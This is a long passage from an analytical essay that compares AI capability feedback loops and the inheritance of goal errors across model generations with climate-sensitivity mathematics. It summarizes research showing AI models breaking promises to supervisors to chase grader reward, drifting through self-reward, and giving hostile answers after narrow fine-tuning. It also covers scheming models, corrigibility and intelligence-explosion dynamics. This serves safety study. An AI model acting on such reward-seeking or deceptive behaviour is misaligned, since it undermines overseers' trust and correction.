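Nobody seems to have published this comparison with Roe and Baker, but the equation simplifies a standard one. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that the rate of technological progress depends on research input raised to a power λ and on the existing level of technology raised to a power 1 − β. (This λ is unrelated to the climate's λ.) If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. At a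 steady rate of progress, growth in research input offsets the growing difficulty, which requires λ × (n + s·g) = β × g. Dividing by β gives the equation above, with r equal to λ/β.

Cunningham and colleagues use a more detailed version, in which the strength of the loop is the product of r and two other quantities that together correspond to s. They set r at about 1, because software efficiency and research input had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They find that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the average increase per point since early 2025 has been about 9 percent, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which probably overstate the benefit. That corresponds to a feedback factor of about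 0.6, which is close to the climate's 0.65 only by coincidence, and a gain of about 2.4. They think the feedback factor has been rising.

When AI earns money, companies buy more computers and data, so part of n is a result of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research loop and these economic loops add up, as those of climate feedbacks do, and that growth accelerates by itself if the sum exceeds 1. On its own, a research loop of strength 0.7 has a gain of 3.3 and an economic loop of strength 0.2 has a gain of 1.25, but together they have a gain of 10. The economic loops are slower because building data centres and chip factories takes years.

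### Estimates of r

To measure r, researchers divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research input over the same period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two rates, measured in doublings, is 1.07. Tadepalli focuses on the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, because that determines how many automated researchers a laboratory can run on the computers it has. Most earlier estimates used the computing needed to train a model instead.

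Tadepalli compares his result with earlier estimates of r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which shaped much of the later work, gave a range of 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central value of 1.2. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill estimated it for several fields of AI in 2025. The last column of the table gives the automated share at which r·s reaches 1, using the central estimate.

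| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Critical automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.53 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | none, even at full automation |

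Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. The central values of r tend to be above 1, but they aren't five independent measurements of the same quantity. Two are for computer vision, and progress at chess may be a poor guide to progress in language models.

Even the basic data are poor. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how fast efficiency grows. Prices for running models that reach a fixed score on a science test imply a factor of 3.2 a year, the computing needed to train language models implies 2.7, and the estimate for computer vision is 2.5. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues, is 1.09. They retrained old models with and without particular innovations, and attributed almost all of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more at larger scales. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale.

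Gundlach's result suggests that the usual estimates of r are too high for a loop that runs on software alone. Computing power and software improved together, so some of what looks like better software may have depended on bigger computers. Those gains would be smaller if the stock of computers were fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and also lists reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. They also count a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. If so, an improvement could increase research input by more than its own size, and s could exceed 1.

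The count of researchers is another weak point. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. If neighbouring fields also contributed and grew at a different rate, their estimate of r is wrong, but we can't tell in which direction without knowing how fast those fields grew.

### Why automation widens the uncertainty

The next table applies the gain formula to three values of r from Tadepalli's distribution, treated as log-normal: the 5th percentile (about 0.52), the median (about 1.07) and the 95th percentile (about 2.2).

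| Automated share s | Gain if r is 0.52 | Gain if r is 1.07 | Gain if r is 2.2 | Chance that r·s is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | none | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 6.9 | none | 36% |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | none | none | 56% |

r is equally uncertain in every row. When AI contributes little to research, even a large error in r changes the gain only moderately, from 1.1 to 1.8 in the first row. At s = 0.8, the same error makes the difference between a modest speed-up and growth with no steady rate.

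This happens because the feedback factor is r multiplied by s, so doubling s doubles both its central value and its standard deviation. Climate scientists had to reduce the uncertainty about a feedback factor that stayed roughly constant while they studied it. But people who study AI need to learn about r at least as fast as automation spreads just to keep the uncertainty about r·s from growing.

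According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. That share isn't the same as s, because AI may take over the easier work first, and the remaining work may limit the pace of progress.

### Computing power, people and data

Tadepalli notes that researchers have used up some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. These diminishing returns are already included in r, so subtracting a further allowance for harder ideas would count them twice. But r describes past conditions, and other constraints could lower r or s as the loop speeds up.

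The most disputed of these is computing power. Laboratories need it both to run the AI that proposes ideas and to test those ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold and computing power doesn't grow, each researcher can run only a hundredth as many experiments.

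Whether this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, computing and research labour are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with more labour could make do with fewer experiments. Their alternative model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing as the largest models grow. In that model the two are strong complements, so one can replace almost none of the other. Extra AI labour would then add almost nothing once computing ran short, and s would fall towards zero.

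Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient software doesn't by itself remove this bottleneck. It reduces the computing needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, so an experiment near the frontier would still take up as large a share of a laboratory's computers. Laboratories could avoid the problem if small experiments reliably predicted what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, but the benefits of some innovations only appear in large ones. Whitfill and Wu had little data on computing and wages, so their results don't strongly favour either answer.

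Work that AI can't do could also hold research back. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that all contribute to progress. In the model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks fast enough, because otherwise people become the bottleneck. AI must also become more efficient fast enough at the tasks it can do. Otherwise, laboratories have to spread the same computing over more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not grow.

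The need for human labor limits research less when abundant work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the tasks with unlimited computing, while people concentrate on the last tenth. If research requires all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it can rise about 370-fold. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the spread of AI to new tasks, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and the model leaves out the computing that experiments need.

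The loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system in which AI helps to improve only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses half of the computing, cutting the first process's share to a tenth reduces the total by 45 percent, and eliminating it reduces the total by only 50 percent. After the tenfold cut, further improvements to the first process therefore save little unless someone also improves the second. They call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Measurements taken during a growth spurt could put r·s above 1, even though the acceleration would soon end.

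Training data could also be a constraint. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers now rely more on having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This works well for mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers quickly, and it may also work for AI research. In biology, checking an answer often requires slow and expensive experiments.

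### Delays and ceilings

Above the threshold, Jones's equation gives infinite progress at a finite date. Chan and colleagues calculate how growth would accelerate if AI did all the research and r stayed at about 1.4, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months.

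Ord shows that this last result depends on treating the loop as continuous. In reality, each trip around it takes time, which he calls the generation time. He uses an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if a generation can never take less than a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and 48 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

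Generations vary widely in length. AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that gives it instructions and tools, but Ord expects gains from that alone to run out quickly. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology can take decades. He thinks progress would probably accelerate while generations became shorter, settle at a new and much faster exponential rate when they could shrink no further, and finally level off. The minimum generation time acts like the ocean, which delays warming so that even a planet with an f of 1 has a finite temperature at any finite date.

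The final levelling off depends on how far software can improve. Ord represents this limit by subtracting a quadratic term from the growth equation, just as Zaliapin and Ghil added one to the Earth's energy balance. The limit could come from the mathematics of intelligence, the physics of silicon chips, neural networks as a method, or a lack of suitable data. An explosion could therefore end far below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

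A ceiling on software improvement matters more when r is only slightly above 1. At an r of 1.4, a tenfold acceleration requires about 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold improvement in software. If r were 1.1 and ideas were equally hard to find, each doubling would speed up progress much less, so a tenfold acceleration would take five years and a ten-billion-fold improvement. If software could improve only a thousandfold, progress would become about 15 times faster at an r of 1.4 before reaching the limit, but only twice as fast at an r of 1.1.

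Nobody has a good estimate of the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's simulation relied partly on interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one author conceded that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulation had assumed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The far tail of their results therefore depends on the least certain input, much as the far tail of climate sensitivity depends on how feedbacks behave in a much hotter climate.

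### Differences from the climate

The most important difference is that the evidence rules out values of f above 1 for the climate but not for AI. The Earth's climate has a long, stable record, so Roe and Baker could dismiss the small part of their bell curve above 1. People have never run the AI loop with a large automated share, so its past stability is evidence only about small values of s. More than half of Tadepalli's distribution for r lies above 1, and cutting it off there would remove the possibility that researchers are trying to assess.

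A constant forcing leads to a new, constant temperature in the climate, whereas the loop in AI amplifies a growth rate. Errors in a growth rate compound, so even a modest amplification can make an enormous difference to the level of technology. In the earlier example, an r of 1.2 led to 3 doublings a year and an r of 1.6 led to 8. After two years, software efficiency would have grown 64-fold in the first case and about 65,000-fold in the second, unless it reached a ceiling.

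The AI loop also approaches its final state much faster. Suppose that s suddenly rises from 0 to 0.5 or 0.8, that r is 1.2, that outside input doubles every year, and that parallel researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Jones's equation then gives the growth rate t years later as

g = (steady rate)/(1 + (gain − 1) × 2^(−t))

With an s of 0.5, software efficiency is doubling 1.7 times a year after one year and 2.9 times a year after five, close to its final rate of 3. With an s of 0.8, it is doubling 2.3 times a year after one year and 17 times a year after five, and its final rate is 30. As with the climate, the more sensitive case takes longer to approach its final rate, but the time needed to get halfway grows only with the logarithm of the gain. For a planet with a deep ocean, the response time grows roughly with the square of the gain and can reach centuries. AI therefore allows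 much less time than the climate to react between the first signs of strong feedback and its main effects.

Finally, AI capability has no agreed scale, unlike temperature. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear on the usual Elo scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Using efficiency as the measure avoids this problem in the models because efficiency has clear units, but a large gain in efficiency need not bring an equal gain in everything people want AI to do. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop can accelerate even if AI improves only at the narrow skills that make its own software more efficient. Broader abilities might improve much more slowly, particularly where nobody can quickly check the answers.

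## Could errors in an AI system's goals amplify in the same way?

Errors in an AI system's goals could amplify in the same way if AI systems help train their successors and pass on their flaws. The loop that may speed up AI research would then also carry errors from each model to the next. But much of the evidence about how AI goals go wrong comes from single rounds of training, which don't involve such a loop, so feedback explains only part of the uncertainty.

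For AI, the uncertainty is about how far a trained system's aims differ from those its developers intended. Developers instil aims indirectly, by rewarding good behaviour or supplying examples of it, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, which earned the same reward as long as the coin stayed there.

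### Feedback, steep responses and disagreement

People often run together three reasons why the range of possible goals is wide.

In a feedback loop, an error returns as an input to the process that produced it, so it can grow from round to round. If the feedback factor f is constant, the final error has the form Roe and Baker described, and symmetric uncertainty about f becomes lopsided uncertainty about its size.

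A steep response turns a small change in training into a large change in behaviour, but amplifies it only once. If the response is ten times as large as the change, an error of ±0.1 in the input becomes an error of ±1 in the output. That can be a serious problem, but the error stays symmetric, and the response does not become infinite at some critical value.

The range of predicted goals can also be wide because theories disagree, even if nothing amplifies any error. Two groups may expect different goals from the same training because they start from different assumptions, much as Lewis and the 2020 assessment derived different climate sensitivities from similar evidence.

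### How errors could build up across generations

Older models already help to train newer ones. Zephaniah Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, note that they write candidate answers for the new model to learn from, or rank the answers it gives. (Zephaniah Roe is not the climate scientist Gerard Roe.) Let f be the fraction of a model's goal error that its successor inherits after all attempts at correction, and let d be the fresh error that each round of training adds. Then

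new error = f × old error + d

If f is below 1, the error levels off at d/(1 − f), the value at which the new error equals the old one. This is the climate formula with d in place of the 1.2°C of direct warming. The table starts with a model whose error is d and gives all errors as multiples of d.

| f | 1st model | 2nd | 5th | 10th | 20th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
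| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 16 | 57 | no limit |

It is hard to predict the outcome from the first few generations, just as it is hard to predict the final warming from early warming. By the second model, the error is 1.9d if f is 0.9 and 2.1d if f is 1.1, although it will level off if f is 0.9 and grow without limit if f is 1.1.

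The long upper tail also takes time to develop. If the best estimate of f is 0.7, give or take 0.2, the error eventually settles at 3.3d, with a range of 2d to 10d. By the fifth model, the error is only 2.8d, and the same uncertainty about f gives a range of 1.9d to 4.1d.

These figures apply only if every fresh error points in the same direction. If each is equally likely to point either way, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error settles at about 1.2 times the typical fresh error when f is 0.5 and 2.3 times when f is 0.9, instead of 2 and 10 times. A consistent bias, such as graders' preference for flattering answers, is therefore more dangerous than a random flaw of the same size.

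Nobody has measured f for AI systems that do much of the work of training their successors. Even defining f is hard, because goal error, like AI capability, has no agreed unit. For example, if a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of cases, its successor in 0.2 percent and the next model in 0.4 percent, the error rate doubles each time, so f could be 2. But if we measure error by the logarithm of that rate, it grows by the same amount each time, which fits an f of 1 with a constant d.

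### Would a corrigible system correct its own flaws?

In 2017, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-known argument that f could be below 1. He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control.

Most agents would want to build successors that share their own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of what people want, the distortion persists, and each new generation may add to it. A corrigible agent would instead want successors that share its overseers' preferences. Even if it understands those preferences poorly, it can tell that the overseers would like the next system to understand them better, so each generation would correct some of the error it inherited. Christiano concludes that developers need not specify human values exactly. They need only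 get close enough for this correction to take over, and a broad range of starting points, a "basin of attraction", would be close enough.

Getting close enough may not be very hard. A system doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want its off-switch to work and don't want to be lied to. Christiano expects such predictions to improve as systems become more capable. But his argument excludes agents that cooperate only because cooperation serves their own long-term goals. A slight difference in goals could turn such an agent against its overseers.

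Yudkowsky worried that a system could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principles. Christiano answered that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, instead of being a principle that it stops to reconsider. Other critics doubt that the basin exists, because a system that keeps learning may change its goals as its understanding of the world changes, and nobody knows how to prevent this. Christiano's defenders agree, but say the problem applies to every kind of goal, so it is no special reason to doubt corrigibility.

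A more practical objection is that developers can't measure corrigibility well, because it depends partly on the motive behind an action, which is hard to observe. With a good measure, they could train each system to avoid any action that would make it less corrigible. One commenter compared a corrigible system to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can correct almost any fault from the ground, unless they upload software that stops the probe from receiving updates.

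Letting the correction weaken as the error grows puts both sides of this dispute into one equation:

new error = f × old error + b × (old error)² + d

The squared term acts like feedbacks that strengthen with warming. For example, if f = 0.5, b = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the error stays the same from one generation to the next at two values, about 1.4 and 3.6. A model whose error is below 3.6 is in the basin, and its successors' errors approach 1.4. If its error is above 3.6, each successor is worse than the last. With the same f and b but d above 0.625, there is no basin, and the error grows from any starting point. Christiano's optimism amounts to a belief that b and d are small.

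In *Training for Alignment*, the economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) use a different model, in which a developer can train an agent in only some situations. The agent changes its own bias in response, and the new bias determines what it does in all other situations. "Corrigibility", by which they mean that the agent's preferences change easily, helps the developer if the set of possible biases is known and includes full alignment. Otherwise it can do harm, because the preferences can also change for the worse.

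### Flawed judges

Errors in an AI system's goals could grow because they can weaken the process meant to correct them. If a model biased toward flattery ranks its successor's answers, it will tend to reward flattery. If the successor is slightly more biased than its judge was, and then judges the next model, f is above 1.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, closed this loop completely by training a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on its own ratings. The model answered questions that were mostly about itself, then gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Training made the highly rated answers more likely. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, using one wording of the reward request for half the runs and another for the rest, and no two runs had quite the same result. One model became a Party loyalist, another expressed love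 for the universe, and another rewarded itself for declaring that its answer deserved full marks. Before training, the model had always correctly identified itself as Qwen3.5, but some of the trained versions claimed to be other systems.

This is real feedback, and it turned small random differences into large ones. But it is an extreme case, because no person or outside test constrained the rewards. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project.

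AI can strengthen correction where an outside test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods reduced all ten and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because an automated researcher is more dangerous where only fallible human judgement can check its work, since its errors may go unnoticed.

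The value of f may therefore differ between kinds of error. Suppose that successors inherit 30 percent of the errors that benchmarks can detect and 90 percent of the others, and that each generation adds equal amounts of both. The detectable errors settle at about 1.4 times the amount added each generation, and the others at 10 times. After enough generations, benchmarks would miss nearly nine tenths of the total error, so good test scores would be weak evidence that the total is small.

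### Experiments on inherited traits

Zephaniah Roe and colleagues have come closest to measuring f. They trained language models to show one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity. They then trained each new model on the outputs of the one before, and had another AI score the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later.

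When each cycle restarted from the original model and only text passed to the next generation, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials, in which the models learned from documents instead of conversations, only 12 showed amplification. Amplification in the conversation trials was also fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers instilled it with 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when they used 26. Ten attempts to reproduce that growth with different random numbers all failed. When traits grew, the text usually deteriorated, once into a string of lucky emojis.

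The result changed when each cycle continued from the previous model. In these trials, each cycle trained the new model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Traits then grew reliably under many settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the text remained fairly coherent. Restarting each cycle from the original model removed nearly all of this growth.

These experiments test a genuine loop. They suggest that f is usually 1 or less when models only imitate their predecessors, and can exceed 1 when training keeps pushing in the same direction. Zephaniah Roe and colleagues find it reassuring that traits persist without growing stronger from one model to the next. But they introduced each trait only once, so d was zero after the first cycle. In some runs a trait kept its strength for at least 20 cycles, which implies an f very close to 1 (at 0.95, only 36 percent of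 the trait's strength would have remained). If each generation also added a fresh error, an f that close to 1 would let the errors accumulate almost in full. The models and datasets were also small, so these values may not hold for frontier systems.

Filtering the text that passes between models may not stop one from inheriting another's traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. These results show that a trait can pass through seemingly unrelated data, which keeps f above zero. The main experiments covered only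 one generation, so they do not show that the trait grows from one generation to the next.

### Growth within one training run

A loop can also operate within a single round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model learns from its own answers, so reinforcing a habit makes it appear more often, which creates more chances to reinforce it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" effects in simulations. They can strengthen a behaviour that the reward does not favour, only because the model showed it at the start.

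Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If one can judge a trait from the answers alone,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with w

where w is the factor by which an update changes the probability of an answer. A trait that happens to accompany successful answers therefore spreads, even if it does nothing to make them successful. They tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions containing a hint from the user. Training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The equation closely tracked how the influence of wrong hints changed over 100 updates.

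For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, the equation implies that each update multiplies the odds of the trait by the average w of answers with it divided by the average w of answers without it. Small differences in this ratio can greatly change the outcome. Suppose one answer in a thousand has the trait at first. If the ratio stays at 1.10, about 93 percent of answers have the trait after 100 updates. If it stays at 1.05, only about 12 percent do. This feedback loop differs in form from Roe and Baker's because the trait spreads until nearly every answer has it, instead of settling at d/(1 − f).

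Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a larger project by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several laboratories, extends this approach with a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward for its own sake, that work in many settings.

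Højmark and colleagues found such a tendency growing in a real system. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

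Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates at which the copies broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. It also sided with the grader more often in tests of harmless coding-style choices, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and a fictional European law, changed little. In a separate test, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised the average gap on one of these style choices from 33 to 86 points.

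The increase fits the kind of selection that the Price equation describes, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause because it only measures a trait at several times. A steady push from the reward could produce the same trend without any amplifying feedback. The result also may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. That small study of a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every training run produces reward-seeking.

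Reward-seeking also affects the loop across generations. A model that tracks its grader's preferences will tend to score well on alignment tests, whether or not it shares its developers' aims. Further training may then teach it only what the tests reward. As reward-seeking grows, correction becomes less effective, which makes b larger in the equation for the basin.

### A steep response without a loop

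The most widely discussed evidence of fragile goals involves no feedback between generations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It did this about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same code but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

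A small change in what the examples implied about the model's purpose therefore changed its behaviour across many subjects. Such a steep response makes d hard to predict. Højmark and colleagues review later work that found a similar spread from training on overt cheating. Instructions that make the cheating acceptable during training reduce the spread but do not always prevent it.

The response can also be steep in a good direction. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2026 that training on beneficial traits such as truthfulness and fairness, in fields such as health and education, also improved behaviour in situations not covered by the training. A good dataset may therefore be unusually effective, because its effects generalise as those of a bad dataset can.

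### How much can feedback explain?

Some of the uncertainty is disagreement about what training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares two kinds of model that behave alike in training. One seeks whatever training rewards for its own sake, while the other, a schemer, does so only to protect a long-term goal. Both benefit from having a single aim that applies everywhere. But a schemer must also reason about when to stop cooperating, and that reasoning may fade if training never uses it. Whether it fades depends on how neural networks learn, and neither answer involves an amplified error.

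Researchers also disagree about how hard the whole problem is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Measurements of today's models can't settle that concern, because it is about systems nobody has built.

In the recursion, the final error is d multiplied by the gain, 1/(1 − f), so feedback magnifies any uncertainty about d. If steep responses leave d uncertain by a factor of 10, and f lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the gain lies between 2 and 10, a factor of 5, and the final error is uncertain by a factor of 50. Feedback contributes less than half of that range on a logarithmic scale. If f could be as high as 0.99, the gain could reach 100, and feedback would contribute more than the uncertainty about d. If f could exceed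 1, the final error would have no upper bound unless the number of generations were limited.

Feedback probably explains little of the uncertainty today, because people still choose most of the aims of training and test the results, and few generations of models have had much influence on their successors. It will explain more if AI systems take over designing training and judging the results. As with the capability loop, there is no long record of stability to rule out values of f above 1.

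## What evidence could narrow the uncertainty about AI?

Climate scientists narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining studies of individual feedbacks, the warming observed so far, and evidence from climates of the distant past. AI has a rough counterpart to each, since researchers can measure how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI, track the growth of overall capability, and study earlier technologies. The first two kinds of evidence suggest that the capability loop grew stronger between 2025 and late 2026, but neither shows how close its feedback factor is to 1. Researchers can learn little from earlier technologies about a loop in which AI does most of the research.

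### How much does AI speed up the work?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first careful trial of how AI affects the speed of people's work. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters because much of the later evidence is self-reported.

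METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI now saved the returning developers 18 percent of their time and the new recruits 4 percent, though both error ranges extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and this problem will grow as AI improves. Comparing this year's AI with last year's, instead of with no AI, might reduce the problem. It would also come closer to measuring how much the latest improvement in AI adds to research, which is the quantity the loop equation requires.

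Surveys are easier to run. METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs that were previously not worth doing, such as building an interactive display for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and judged that an internal staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small.

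Estimating the automated share, s, and so the strength of the loop, requires speed-ups at two dates and the improvement in software between them. The people METR surveyed thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. That is a 1.54-fold increase, or 0.62 doublings. If software efficiency grew 2.5-fold over that year, or 1.32 doublings, then s is 0.62/1.32, or about 0.47. With the r of 1.07 that Tadepalli estimated, the feedback factor is about 0.5.

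This is only an illustration, because METR recruited most of these people through GitHub, universities and its own contacts, and they gave the 2025 figure from memory. But it shows how a survey can be useful even if people exaggerate, since the exaggeration cancels out if they overstate the benefit by the same factor each time. METR hopes to survey the same people again.

### From faster coding to faster research

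Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated what this implies for research, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and that output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

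The estimate stays close to 2.8 whether code and other work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, extra code is worth less, so researchers will move their time to other work. An eightfold increase in code then implies that AI has made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive, which frees a lot of time. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will spend more time coding, so a much smaller gain in productivity per hour explains the same increase.

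The quality of the code matters more than the amount. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, or write code that nobody needed. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. The table shows the calculation with the amount of computing held constant.

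| Quantity compared with its level before AI | All code counted equally | After allowing for longer code |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Overall speed of research | 1.8 | 1.5 |

An eightfold increase in coding therefore less than doubles the speed of research. By the same rule, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double that speed. Applying the exponent of 0.55 to the survey example lowers its feedback factor from 0.5 to just under 0.3. These figures exclude the help AI gives with work other than coding, so they could be too low.

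### What can a faster trend show?

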